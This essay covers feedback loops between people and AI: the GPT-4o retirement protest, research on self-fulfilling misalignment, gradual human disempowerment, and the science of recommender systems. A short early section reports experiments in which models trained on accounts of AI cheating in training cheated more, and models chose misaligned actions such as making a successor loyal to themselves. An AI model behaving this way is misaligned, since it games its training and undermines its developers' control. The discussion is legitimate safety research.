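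OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1 per cent of users chose the model on a given day, which would be half a million people out of 500 million. That share may understate demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. The company credited the model's defenders with shaping GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm.

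In Wu's data, the protest peaked around this second withdrawal, but OpenAI went ahead with it. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March. GPT-4o stayed available to software developers, though Wu notes that the updated version used in ChatGPT did not, and that the newest fixed version still offered was from November 2024. Protest had brought the model back for six months and influenced its successors. The protesters' arguments were much the same both times, but by February most customers had switched to other models, so OpenAI probably had less to lose by refusing.

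### Writing about AI

People who write about AI also help to train it, because developers use public text as training data. A novelist who invents a murderous computer and a researcher who explains how an AI system might deceive its makers both add to what models learn about AI. According to the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, a model that has learned from many such descriptions will be more likely to behave that way when it is told that it is an AI assistant. "Misalignment" means acting against the intentions of the people the model is supposed to serve. This would not require a motive, because the model has learned to predict text in which AI systems often behave badly.

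Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give an example from outside the laboratory. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody or hostile. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. With a few lines of prompting, people could then get a similar character out of other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1. This shows that the models had learned the character, but not that they would adopt it unprompted.

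In January 2025, Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training a model on descriptions of an AI's behaviour changes how the model behaves. They continued training one copy of a model on invented documents saying that Claude cheats to get high scores in training, and another copy on documents saying that it does not. None of the documents showed how to cheat, but the first copy cheated more. The kind of further training that companies give their products removed the worst of this behaviour.

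Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, went further and trained four models almost from the beginning, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced a temptation. The systems gave in to it in one model's documents and resisted it in the other's. The researchers then gave each model two sets of questions that offered a choice between two actions, such as making its successor loyal to the developers or to itself. The added documents covered situations like those in the first set but had not been written for the second. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action.

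| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The benefit of training on examples of good behaviour mostly survived further training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the examples only in the last 1 per cent of initial training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout.

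The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. A model choosing at random would score 50 per cent, so the rise from 45 to 51 per cent moved the model from slightly better than chance to about chance. The score did not rise on the other questions, and after further training this model was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Removing discussion of AI did help, but the filter removed neutral and favourable passages as well as alarming ones, so it is unclear which removals mattered. Tice and colleagues also acknowledge that their models are much less capable than the best ones and that short questions with two answers are a crude test. The experiment is a good reason for developers to add examples of AI behaving well, but it is not strong evidence that writers should stop describing the dangers.

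The way descriptions of AI change later models is closer to a self-fulfilling prophecy than to a looping effect, Ian Hacking's term for what happens when people react to being classified. The people Hacking described know about the label, but a language model can change simply because a developer trained the next version on some text, whether or not the model can recognise the text as being about itself. The Sydney case is fairly similar to a looping effect, since writing about one chatbot affected later ones, which gave people new behaviour to write about. The two experiments tested only how descriptions change models, not whether the changed models lead people to describe AI differently.

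### Whether people will lose their influence

Tice and colleagues used language models to write nearly fifteen million documents. Constitutional AI replaces human raters' judgements with a model's. If developers continue in this direction, people's writing and ratings will shape AI systems less, and people will have to rely more on written rules, protest and law.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about society as a whole. They think people influence governments, economies and cultures both explicitly, as when they vote or boycott a company, and implicitly, by being needed. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to educate and listen to them. Companies serve consumers because consumers have money, which most of them earn by working. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century.

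If AI systems did most of the work, people's implicit influence would fade. Their explicit influence would weaken too, since a strike achieves nothing when employers don't need the strikers' work. This could happen even if every AI system obeyed, because companies and states that insisted on keeping people involved would lose to competitors that did not. One institution could not easily make up for another. If a government taxed the profits of AI and shared them out, for example, citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose control of their future, perhaps without noticing in time.

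Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario is technological determinism with some social detail added. It includes feedback that makes things worse but none that corrects them, and people slide towards disaster without organising against it. Jedlička expects conflict long before the disaster, since people act on what they think is coming as well as on what has already happened.

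The GPT-4o protest is a small example of such a correction, because OpenAI reversed its decision within days. It also illustrates the opposite view, because the protesters were customers and seem to have lost their leverage once the company no longer needed to satisfy them. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the decline is inevitable, but Kulveit and colleagues claim only that it could happen. Ruling it out would require showing that people could still organise effectively after losing their economic importance.

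Another objection is that people would still own the AI systems. If the systems reliably did what their owners wanted, the owners would keep their power and everyone else would lose theirs. That extreme concentration of power would be bad, but it would not be the disempowerment of humanity. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that owners who slowed things down to keep control would fall behind those who left the decisions to AI. This is plausible for companies in fierce competition, but less so for a government that can set rules for all of them.

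Their best evidence is the rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or similar sources and can neglect its citizens. But Norway has a lot of oil money and a responsive government, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when the oil was found. If so, institutions built while people are still needed might last.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the decline in human influence, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, and the proportion of popular culture that AI produces. AI companies could publish similar figures about training, starting with how much of the training text and how many of the judgements used in training came from people.

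## How the feedback loop between users and recommender systems works

A recommender affects what people can respond to, even when it learns only from their responses. Researchers have worked out the consequences, mostly with mathematics and simulated users. Some of their results hold regardless of whether or how Ruth's tastes change, while others hold only if her tastes change in a particular way.

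### One turn of the loop

Suppose that in January the music service knows little about Ruth. She has finished three of the four jazz tracks it showed her, and one of the four folk tracks. In truth she likes both equally and would finish 60 per cent of either, but eight tracks are too few to reveal that. The service estimates that she will finish 75 per cent of jazz tracks and 25 per cent of folk tracks. The loop then runs as follows:

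1. *Exposure.* The app shows whichever genre has the higher estimate, which is jazz.
2. *Response.* Ruth finishes about 60 per cent of the tracks.
3. *Logging.* The service records those plays. It has nothing new to record about folk.
4. *Retraining.* The estimate for jazz falls to about 60 per cent, and the estimate for folk stays at 25.
5. *New exposure.* Since 60 is still more than 25, the app shows jazz again.

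After a year the service has thousands of accurate records and a correct estimate for jazz, but its estimate for folk is as wrong as it was in January because all the new data are about jazz. The loop corrects overestimates, since showing a track produces evidence about it, but can preserve an underestimate indefinitely.

Real systems are less extreme because they also learn from other listeners, and many deliberately show some items whose appeal is uncertain, which engineers call exploration. But the problem seems to occur in practice. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, call such feedback "self-censoring" and infer that a week-long campaign on a Chinese short-video platform accidentally interrupted it by showing viewers a kind of video the system had rarely offered them.

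An ordinary accuracy test can miss the mistake. Engineers often test a new model on logged responses held back from training. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, point out that this favours models similar to the one that chose what people saw. A model that was right about Ruth and folk would score no higher for it, because the log contains almost no folk. List order causes a related problem. Chen and colleagues explain that people click on items partly because they are near the top, so a high rank can produce the clicks that seem to justify it.

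The loop can also change whose data the system has. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, imagine a platform with one group of 495 users and another of 505. In each round, members of the smaller group have a 40 per cent chance of getting a recommendation, and members of the larger group have a 50 per cent chance. Users who get no recommendation leave, and newcomers join the two groups in proportion to their current sizes. The smaller group shrinks, perhaps to a small fraction of users, even though nobody's taste has changed. The next model then has even less data about the people who left.

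### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank charges a borrower a high interest rate because it predicts she may default, the high rate makes her more likely to default.

Let $\theta$ stand for a model's adjustable numbers and $\ell(Z;\theta)$ for its error on a case $Z$. In ordinary machine learning the cases come from a fixed population. Here they come from $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the population that results when somebody uses model $\theta$. A model is performatively stable if

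$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\ \ell(Z;\theta)$$

and performatively optimal if

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\ \ell(Z;\theta).$$

The formulas differ only in the argument of $\mathcal{D}$. A stable model has the lowest error on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data would give the same model. The optimal model is the one with the lowest error when each candidate is evaluated on the data that *that candidate* would produce. A stable model can therefore have a higher error than another model whose use would have made people's behaviour easier to predict.

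Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their formulas also fit a music app. Suppose the app displays its prediction beside each track as a "match" score, and a high score makes Ruth more likely to keep listening. Let $x$ be 1 for jazz and −1 for folk. The model predicts that she finishes a track with probability $\tfrac12+\theta x$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12+0.2x+0.2\,\theta x$. The first 0.2 is Ruth's own preference for jazz, and the second is how strongly the score affects her.

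Before the app displays any scores, Ruth finishes 70 per cent of jazz tracks. A model trained on those plays displays 70 per cent, which raises the true figure to 74. The next model displays 74, the true figure rises to 74.8, and both soon settle at 75. That model is stable because its scores are correct and retraining no longer changes it. The optimal model displays 83 per cent, although Ruth then finishes only 77 per cent. Its average squared error is still slightly lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188), because her behaviour has become more one-sided and so easier to predict. Ordinary retraining does not reach the optimal model because each round takes the latest data as given, but a system that planned for its own effect on her might.

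Retraining doesn't always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount. $\gamma$ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best model, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the error changes when the data or the model changes. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so the process converges when this ratio is below 1. In Ruth's case, each round removes four fifths of the remaining distance.

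If any of these conditions fails, repeated retraining may never settle on a stable model. Suppose an app predicts whether a road will be busy, and every driver avoids the road when the app predicts traffic and takes it otherwise. If a company retrained the model each day on the previous day's traffic, the prediction would alternate between busy and empty and be wrong every day. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of later research, describes a method that slows the changes from one model to the next to prevent large jumps.

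A stable model can still be a bad one. Under some further conditions, stable models must be close to optimal ones, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable models converge to the one with the highest error when each model's effect on the data is taken into account. High accuracy also doesn't show that a recommender leaves people's behavior unchanged. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to construct predictors that actively shape the data, even though no efficient test can tell their predictions apart from the true outcomes.

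Social scientists described performative models before computer scientists did. The best-known example is the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's history of the Black–Scholes–Merton formula, a method for pricing stock options that economists published in 1973. At first, prices on Chicago's new options exchange fitted the formula poorly. Traders then began carrying sheets of prices calculated from it, and market prices moved closer to the formula until the crash of 1987 made the fit worse again. MacKenzie concluded that traders' use of the formula had helped make it accurate, though cheaper trading probably helped too. A recommender system also changes in response to its users, because the company retrains the model as people respond to it.

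Perdomo and colleagues' basic framework assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same data. If Ruth's taste in April depends on what she heard in February, that assumption fails, and the framework has to include a rule for how tastes change.

### A model in which tastes move

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe both a listener's taste and a track as lists of numbers, one for each quality a track might have. With two qualities, Ruth's taste might be $p=(0.8,\,0.6)$, a strong liking for jazz and a slightly weaker one for folk, while a pure jazz track is $q=(1,\,0)$. Her liking for the track is the product $p^\top q$, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0.8 here. After she hears it, her taste changes:

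$$\tilde p_{t+1} = p_t + \eta\,(p_t^\top q)\,q, \qquad p_{t+1} = \frac{\tilde p_{t+1}}{\lVert \tilde p_{t+1}\rVert}$$

The new taste is the old one plus a step towards the track. The step is larger if she already likes the track, and $\eta$ sets how impressionable she is. The division keeps the list at length 1, so only the balance between jazz and folk matters.

With $\eta=0.5$, the first jazz track moves her $0.5\times0.8=0.4$ toward jazz, to $(1.2,\,0.6)$. Dividing by the vector's length, 1.34, gives about $(0.89,\,0.45)$. A second jazz track moves her to $(0.95,\,0.32)$. Each track cuts folk's weight relative to jazz by a third, and after ten tracks folk has almost disappeared from her taste. If she had disliked jazz and started at $(-0.8,\,0.6)$, the same track would have pushed her further away from it.

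Dean and Morgenstern prove that if a service recommends the same item forever, the listener's taste converges on that item, provided she liked it at least a little at first. This makes it almost trivial for the service to score well. A perfect match for Ruth's original taste would score 1, and the jazz track at first falls short by 0.2. As her taste moves toward the track, the shortfall shrinks to 0.11, then 0.05, and the total shortfall never exceeds about 0.4 however long she listens, even though the service gave her the wrong track.

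If tastes are fixed, $\eta$ is zero and Ruth's taste stays at $(0.8,\,0.6)$. The track falls short by 0.2 every time, so the total shortfall after a hundred plays is 20. This gives the service a reason to look for something better, which it lacks if her taste moves. A company can't reliably tell the two cases apart by checking whether her enjoyment rises, because rising enjoyment could also mean that she has developed a better ear for jazz.

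When a service has fewer items than listeners and gives each listener the item closest to their taste, people who began with slightly different tastes end up with the same taste. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. It can produce as many clusters of taste as there are items, whereas polarisation moves a whole population towards two opposite poles.

They also show how a service could avoid changing a user's taste, by recommending a random mixture of items. Always recommending the closest item works only if that item matches her taste exactly. Suppose the catalogue also has a track at $(0.28,\,0.96)$, mostly folk with a little jazz. This track and the pure jazz track are equally far from Ruth's taste, on opposite sides. If the service picks between them by tossing a coin, their pulls cancel on average, and her taste stays near $(0.8,\,0.6)$. The proof assumes that she becomes less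 impressionable over time, since otherwise each track would keep shifting her taste. The service also has to know her initial taste, which it can learn only by playing her tracks, and this may already change it.

### What the simulations found

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users with fixed tastes and six ways of recommending items to them, including random lists and "ideal" lists based on each user's true tastes. Users knew almost exactly what they liked, but they favoured items near the top of a list. A user would choose the tenth item over the first only if it appealed to her about six times as much. For pairs of similar users, the researchers divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen, then compared this overlap with the overlap under ideal lists.

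When the researchers trained each system once, users' choices became slightly too similar and then recovered. When they retrained the systems repeatedly on choices the systems had influenced, every system except the random one made users more alike than their tastes warranted, with no matching gain in satisfaction. Users who got less out of the system than they would have from ideal lists tended to be the most homogenised. So users' behaviour can become more alike without anybody's taste changing. This assumes that users pay attention to the order of the list, because a user who ignored it would have picked what she liked anyway.

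Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, made the opposite assumption about taste. In their simulation, showing a user an item changes her interest in it slightly, in one direction if she clicks and in the other if she doesn't. They call the loop degenerate if her interests eventually move without limit from where they began. With a fixed pool of 100 items, shown five at a time, every system designed to recommend items the user would like soon narrowed both her strongest interests and its recommendations to five items. Better prediction made the problem worse, since a system given her exact interests caused this narrowing faster than systems that had to learn them.

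Random recommendations also drove interests to extremes, but more slowly. The extremes therefore come from the paper's assumptions about users, and the recommender mainly affects the speed. Jiang and colleagues found that steady exploration and a constantly growing supply of new items could slow or stop the process, since no single item then comes up often enough to push interest in it to an extreme.

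Both of these studies used invented users, but more recent work starts from real records. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) uses Amazon purchase histories and reports what researchers call the diversity paradox, in which each person's purchases became more varied while purchases as a whole concentrated on fewer products. An online shop could produce this by recommending the same few unfamiliar products to everyone.

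Four months later, the same researchers and one new colleague revised the first half of that finding in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). They added listening histories from the music site Last.fm and simulated two years of choices under eight recommenders, retraining each one every month. They also varied how often people took a recommendation, from never to always. At the end of the two years, people who relied more on recommendations generally had more varied listening and, in some cases, more varied shopping. But at any given level of reliance, the variety of each person's choices fell steadily over time. Collective concentration depended on the recommender and the market. With one algorithm on the Amazon data, an index of concentration that runs from 0 to 1 was 0.71 when nobody took recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did. On Last.fm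 the changes were mild.

The paper attributes the fall in individual variety to the feedback loop, but it reports the fall at every level of reliance on recommendations, including zero, when nobody took any. The more likely cause in that case is the rule for unaided choices, under which 40 per cent of the options a person considers are ones they have often chosen before and another 40 per cent are ones popular with everyone.

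The other reason is that Barlacchi and colleagues measure how unevenly a person's choices are spread over the items in her history, and that figure can rise without any change in habits. For example, a listener might always play her favourite artist half the time and somebody new the other half. After two plays she has heard two artists once each, so the index is 0, or perfectly even. After twenty she has heard one artist ten times and ten others once each, and the index is 0.41. The comparison between people who rely more and less on recommendations is better evidence of what recommenders do, although it too depends on the simulated users. *Social Physics* (2026), which appeared in October, still presents the paradox without the revision.

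### Which results depend on psychology

The mistake about Ruth and folk music comes from data collection alone. It would happen to a listener with any tastes, fixed or changing, as long as the service showed her only what it already rated highly. Engineers can therefore reduce the mistake without a theory of taste. Suppose the app shows Ruth 90 jazz tracks and 10 folk tracks, and she finishes 45 and 5. The raw totals make jazz look nine times as attractive. Dividing each total by the chance that the app would show that genre, 0.9 and 0.1, gives 50 for both, which correctly reflects that she finished half the tracks in each genre. Chaney and colleagues tried this kind of weighting and found, in preliminary tests, that it could make users both better off and less alike. Weighting cannot help with tracks the app never shows, because it would require dividing by zero. To learn about those tracks,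 the service has to explore by sometimes playing Ruth music it predicts she will dislike.

The narrowing of people's choices also depends on their habits, such as how much attention they pay to the top of a list and how often they return to old favourites. Researchers can observe these habits fairly directly, so they can check this part of the simulations.

Claims that recommenders push tastes towards extremes, or could pull them back, need a rule for how tastes change, and different rules give opposite advice. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a reader's opinion as a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and let it move towards whatever she reads:

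$$x_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,x_t + \alpha\, r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the position of the article and $\alpha$ is its influence. If the platform shows articles at 1 to everyone whose opinion is above 0.5 and articles at 0 to everyone else, two readers who start at 0.55 and 0.45 end up at opposite extremes. Mixing in randomly chosen articles makes their opinions less extreme, though perhaps not by much. If a fifth of the articles are random, the first reader's articles average 0.9, so her opinion hovers around 0.9 instead of 1. The mixture also lowers engagement in this model, but only because De Pasquale and colleagues assume for simplicity that people engage more with articles they agree with. They note that people also engage with things that enrage them.

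Under Dean and Morgenstern's rule, by contrast, an article the reader dislikes drives her further from it, so showing her the other side could harden her view. Boredom would weaken the loop, as when a listener tires of jazz after a week of it, and Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people do tire of very similar recommendations. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) notes that modellers can either borrow a rule from research on opinions and psychology or try to learn one from data. A simulation can't settle which rule is right, because its users get bored only if somebody has programmed them to. Pappalardo and colleagues say more generally that simulations rest on heavy assumptions and are poor at revealing unexpected effects.

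Knowing the right rule would still not be enough without knowing the size of the effect. I set $\eta$ to 0.5 in Ruth's example to make the arithmetic easy to see. If it were 0.001, her taste would end up in the same place, but the change that took one track would take about 400. Dean and Morgenstern's proof concerns where her taste ends up after unlimited listening. To know how far it could move between January and April, somebody would have to measure $\eta$ in real listeners.

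## What field experiments show about recommender systems

Field experiments compare real users who get different recommendations, so they don't need a theory of how tastes change. The best of them concern politics and short videos, not music. They show that a feed can change what people do and sometimes what they think. It is harder to tell whether the feed changed what people want, because the same result could come from a new belief, different options, a habit or the discovery of an existing taste.

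### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The "For you" tab used an algorithm to reorder those posts, hide some and add posts from other accounts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without X's cooperation, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed surveys both before and after this period.

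About three quarters of the participants (3,759 people) had already been using the algorithmic feed, and the researchers compared those who kept it with those who turned it off. Among the 1,206 people who had avoided the algorithm, they compared those who turned it on with those who stayed off it. The table shows participants' answers at the end of the experiment. The first column gives the average share of a person's policy priorities that matched Republican ones, such as inflation, immigration and crime.

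| Feed before and during the experiment | Republican priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | Negative view of Zelensky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological, then chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological, then algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic, then algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic, then chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

Turning the algorithm on shifted people's answers in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (p = 0.004) on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Turning it off did not move people back. That comparison included three times as many people, so a reversal of the same size would almost certainly have shown up. Neither change affected which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other party. Most of the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents,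 with little change among Democrats, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

After seven weeks, the people who had turned the algorithm on gave much the same answers as its long-standing users. This is consistent with the algorithm having most of its effect within weeks, and with that effect lasting. But nobody in the experiment turned the algorithm on and then off again, so the evidence for a lasting effect comes from comparing two different groups. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may have differed in unmeasured ways, such as a desire for control.

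A ranking of policy areas is a preference, so this experiment comes closer than most to measuring a preference shift. But someone may rank crime higher because she now believes it is rising. Views on the Trump investigations and the war in Ukraine also depend heavily on what people think the facts are. New beliefs probably explain the shift best, although the surveys can't rule out a change in what people value.

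In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi attributes the shift to engagement and amplification rather than direct persuasion. These may well explain why X showed people more conservative posts without anyone at the company intending to convert them, but something in the posts still had to influence people for their opinions to change.

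### Why turning the algorithm off may not undo its effects

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because people start following accounts that the algorithm shows them. The researchers used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in each of a participant's two feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had about 20 per cent more conservative posts, 27 per cent more posts by political activists and 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations. When people follow an activist they found in the algorithmic feed, that activist's posts also appear in their chronological feed, so they still see them after turning the algorithm off.

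The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the change in opinions. Only 2,387 participants shared their account names, and just 556 of those had started on the chronological feed. In this smaller group, 11.7 per cent of those who turned the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who did not, a difference of about ten people. For political activists of any kind, the figures were 14.4 and 12.0 per cent, which is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.061). After adjusting for people's characteristics, the researchers found a clearer increase in the share of conservative activists among the accounts people followed (p = 0.010).

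Evidence about what people saw later comes from the 599 participants who ran the extension at the end. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on led to 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feed. These results make the explanation plausible, but they don't show that following the accounts changed anyone's opinions. To test that, researchers could restore some people's original lists of accounts and see whether their opinions changed back too.

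If the explanation is right, people's options changed and stayed changed because they had altered their own feeds. Similarly, if Ruth saved jazz albums to her library while the app was recommending them, she might keep playing jazz after the recommendations stopped, even if her taste had never changed. To test whether her options explained her listening, someone would have to restore both the app's opening screen and her library.

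### The reminders to go to bed

In April 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms began a week-long campaign against late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips under thirty seconds long, telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For a random tenth of its users, the platform added a small bonus to the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m., until each user had received a clip. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

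During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher in the group that had the bonus, and total use was 2.18 per cent higher. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher, but the increase in total use had faded. Only 18 per cent of the group had received a reminder, which was one short clip in a feed of about 400 videos a day, so the effect on those people must have been much larger than the group average.

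Luo and colleagues don't think the clips persuaded anyone to stay up. They think the platform had been underestimating how much some viewers wanted celebrity videos, and that the campaign gave it the data to correct the mistake. In their model, $\theta$ is how much viewers want such videos and $m_0$ is the platform's estimate, which also sets how many it shows. New data change the estimate to

$$m = (1-\omega)\,m_0 + \omega\,\theta,$$

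where $\omega$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the data are more informative. Because changing the recommendations has a cost, the platform does so only if $m$ is far enough from $m_0$.

Suppose viewers' demand for celebrity videos, $\theta$, is 0.6, the platform's estimate of it is 0.2, and the platform changes the feed only if its estimate moves by more than 0.1. New data move the estimate a fraction $\omega$ of the way towards the true demand. Viewers see few celebrity videos, so the platform learns little from ordinary data and $\omega$ might be 0.1. The estimate then rises to 0.24 and the feed stays the same. If a campaign raises $\omega$ to 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.4 and the platform starts showing more celebrity videos. People then watch more because the feed suits them better, even though their demand has not changed.

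The platform's recommendations changed and stayed different after the bonus ended. Categories that had appeared alongside celebrity videos in users' feeds before the campaign tended to gain the most. To test whether the clips had simply advertised celebrities, Luo and colleagues examined how often people watched a video once the app showed it to them. This rate rose in most categories, but not significantly more in celebrity-related ones. The campaign had no detectable effect on live-stream viewing, which suggests that people had not become fonder of the platform as a whole.

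These results also count against the idea that people developed a new taste for celebrities, because anyone who had should have become especially likely to watch celebrity videos when they appeared. But the model assumes that tastes are fixed, so its fit to the data is not evidence that they were. Two months of different recommendations might have changed people's tastes even if a single clip could not.

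Other results fit the explanation less well. The share of celebrity videos in the feed rose by only 1.5 per cent during the campaign and 0.6 per cent afterwards, while the share of gaming videos rose by 3.9 per cent in both periods. This would be surprising if the platform had discovered a demand for celebrity videos. Luo and colleagues also expected the largest changes among people who had previously received a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates followed that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

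Habit could explain some of this. The platform ranks videos partly by time of day, so people who had got used to watching at 2 a.m. might receive more of whatever is popular at that hour, perhaps gaming videos. Luo and colleagues reject this explanation because they expect habit to repeat old viewing patterns, but a new habit of staying up could change what the platform recommends.

The experiment best supports the view that the different options suited a taste viewers already had, though habit is a serious alternative. To test between these explanations, the platform could have returned half the group to their earlier recommendations after the campaign. An immediate drop in their late-night use would have meant that the recommendations were responsible, while continued use would have meant that the viewers themselves had probably changed. The study also did not measure whether people were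 glad to be watching more, so a "better match" in this model means only that they watched longer.

### Experiments that found small effects or none

Before the X experiment, the largest trials of feed algorithms had found no political effects. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. But their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

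Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut by roughly a third the content that about 23,000 Facebook users saw from like-minded people and pages. This had no measurable effect on their political attitudes either.

Meta made these experiments possible, but it also controlled the algorithm that the researchers used as a comparison. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes around the election to reduce misinformation in its ordinary feed. The chronological feed may therefore have looked worse than it would have at another time.

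*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a video site the researchers built to study YouTube. Participants began with a video on a political issue such as gun control or the minimum wage, then chose from recommendations taken from YouTube. Some were shown mostly videos that took the same side as the one they had just watched, while others were shown an equal mix of both sides. The recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions.

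Participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. In an earlier version of their paper, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), the researchers acknowledged that their design did not address long-term exposure or people who might be especially susceptible. The study is good evidence that a single session of slanted recommendations does not radicalise the average viewer, but it offers little evidence about what years of them might do.

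In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used bots instead of people. Each bot first watched videos from a real person's history. Some bots then watched what that person had watched next, while others used a fixed rule to choose from the recommendations. The bots that followed the recommendations generally ended up with less partisan videos than the person had chosen. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes a co-author, Manoel Ribeiro, making the same point about radical videos. This method isolates what the recommender offers, but it can't show whether recommendations change people's tastes, because bots don't have tastes.

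Researchers have also found an effect from changing how many hostile political posts people see on X. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans, who installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. After leaving the feeds unchanged for three days, the extension spent a week moving hostile political posts down some people's feeds and adding more of them to others'. An LLM scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the extension acted on posts that expressed at least four.

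People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both results were narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.035 and 0.036). Piccardi and colleagues compare the effects to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. Anger and sadness changed while people were scrolling, but emotions did not differ significantly in the survey the next day. The study did not test whether the change in feelings towards the other party lasted beyond that survey.

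Gauthier and colleagues found no change in hostility between the parties, but this does not contradict Piccardi and colleagues' results. Turning on X's own algorithm changes many things about a feed at once, whereas the extension removed about 91 per cent of one especially hostile kind of post. Even if a company's recommender has little effect on hostility between the parties, the company could still reduce that hostility by ranking posts differently.

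### Whether short trials can detect lasting effects

Most people in these experiments had used the platforms for years, so turning an algorithm off for a few weeks may reveal little about its earlier effects. Suppose an algorithm shifts users' opinions towards some limit, closing a fraction $g$ of the remaining distance each week, and that a fraction $d$ of the shift fades each week after users turn it off. After $t$ weeks, new users have undergone a share $1-(1-g)^t$ of the full shift, while long-standing users who turned the algorithm off have lost a share $1-(1-d)^t$.

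If $g$ is 0.3 and $d$ is 0.01, new users make 92 per cent of the full shift in seven weeks, but long-standing users lose only 7 per cent in that time and 12 per cent in three months. These values are invented, but with values like these, an experiment that only turned the algorithm off could miss almost all of a large effect.

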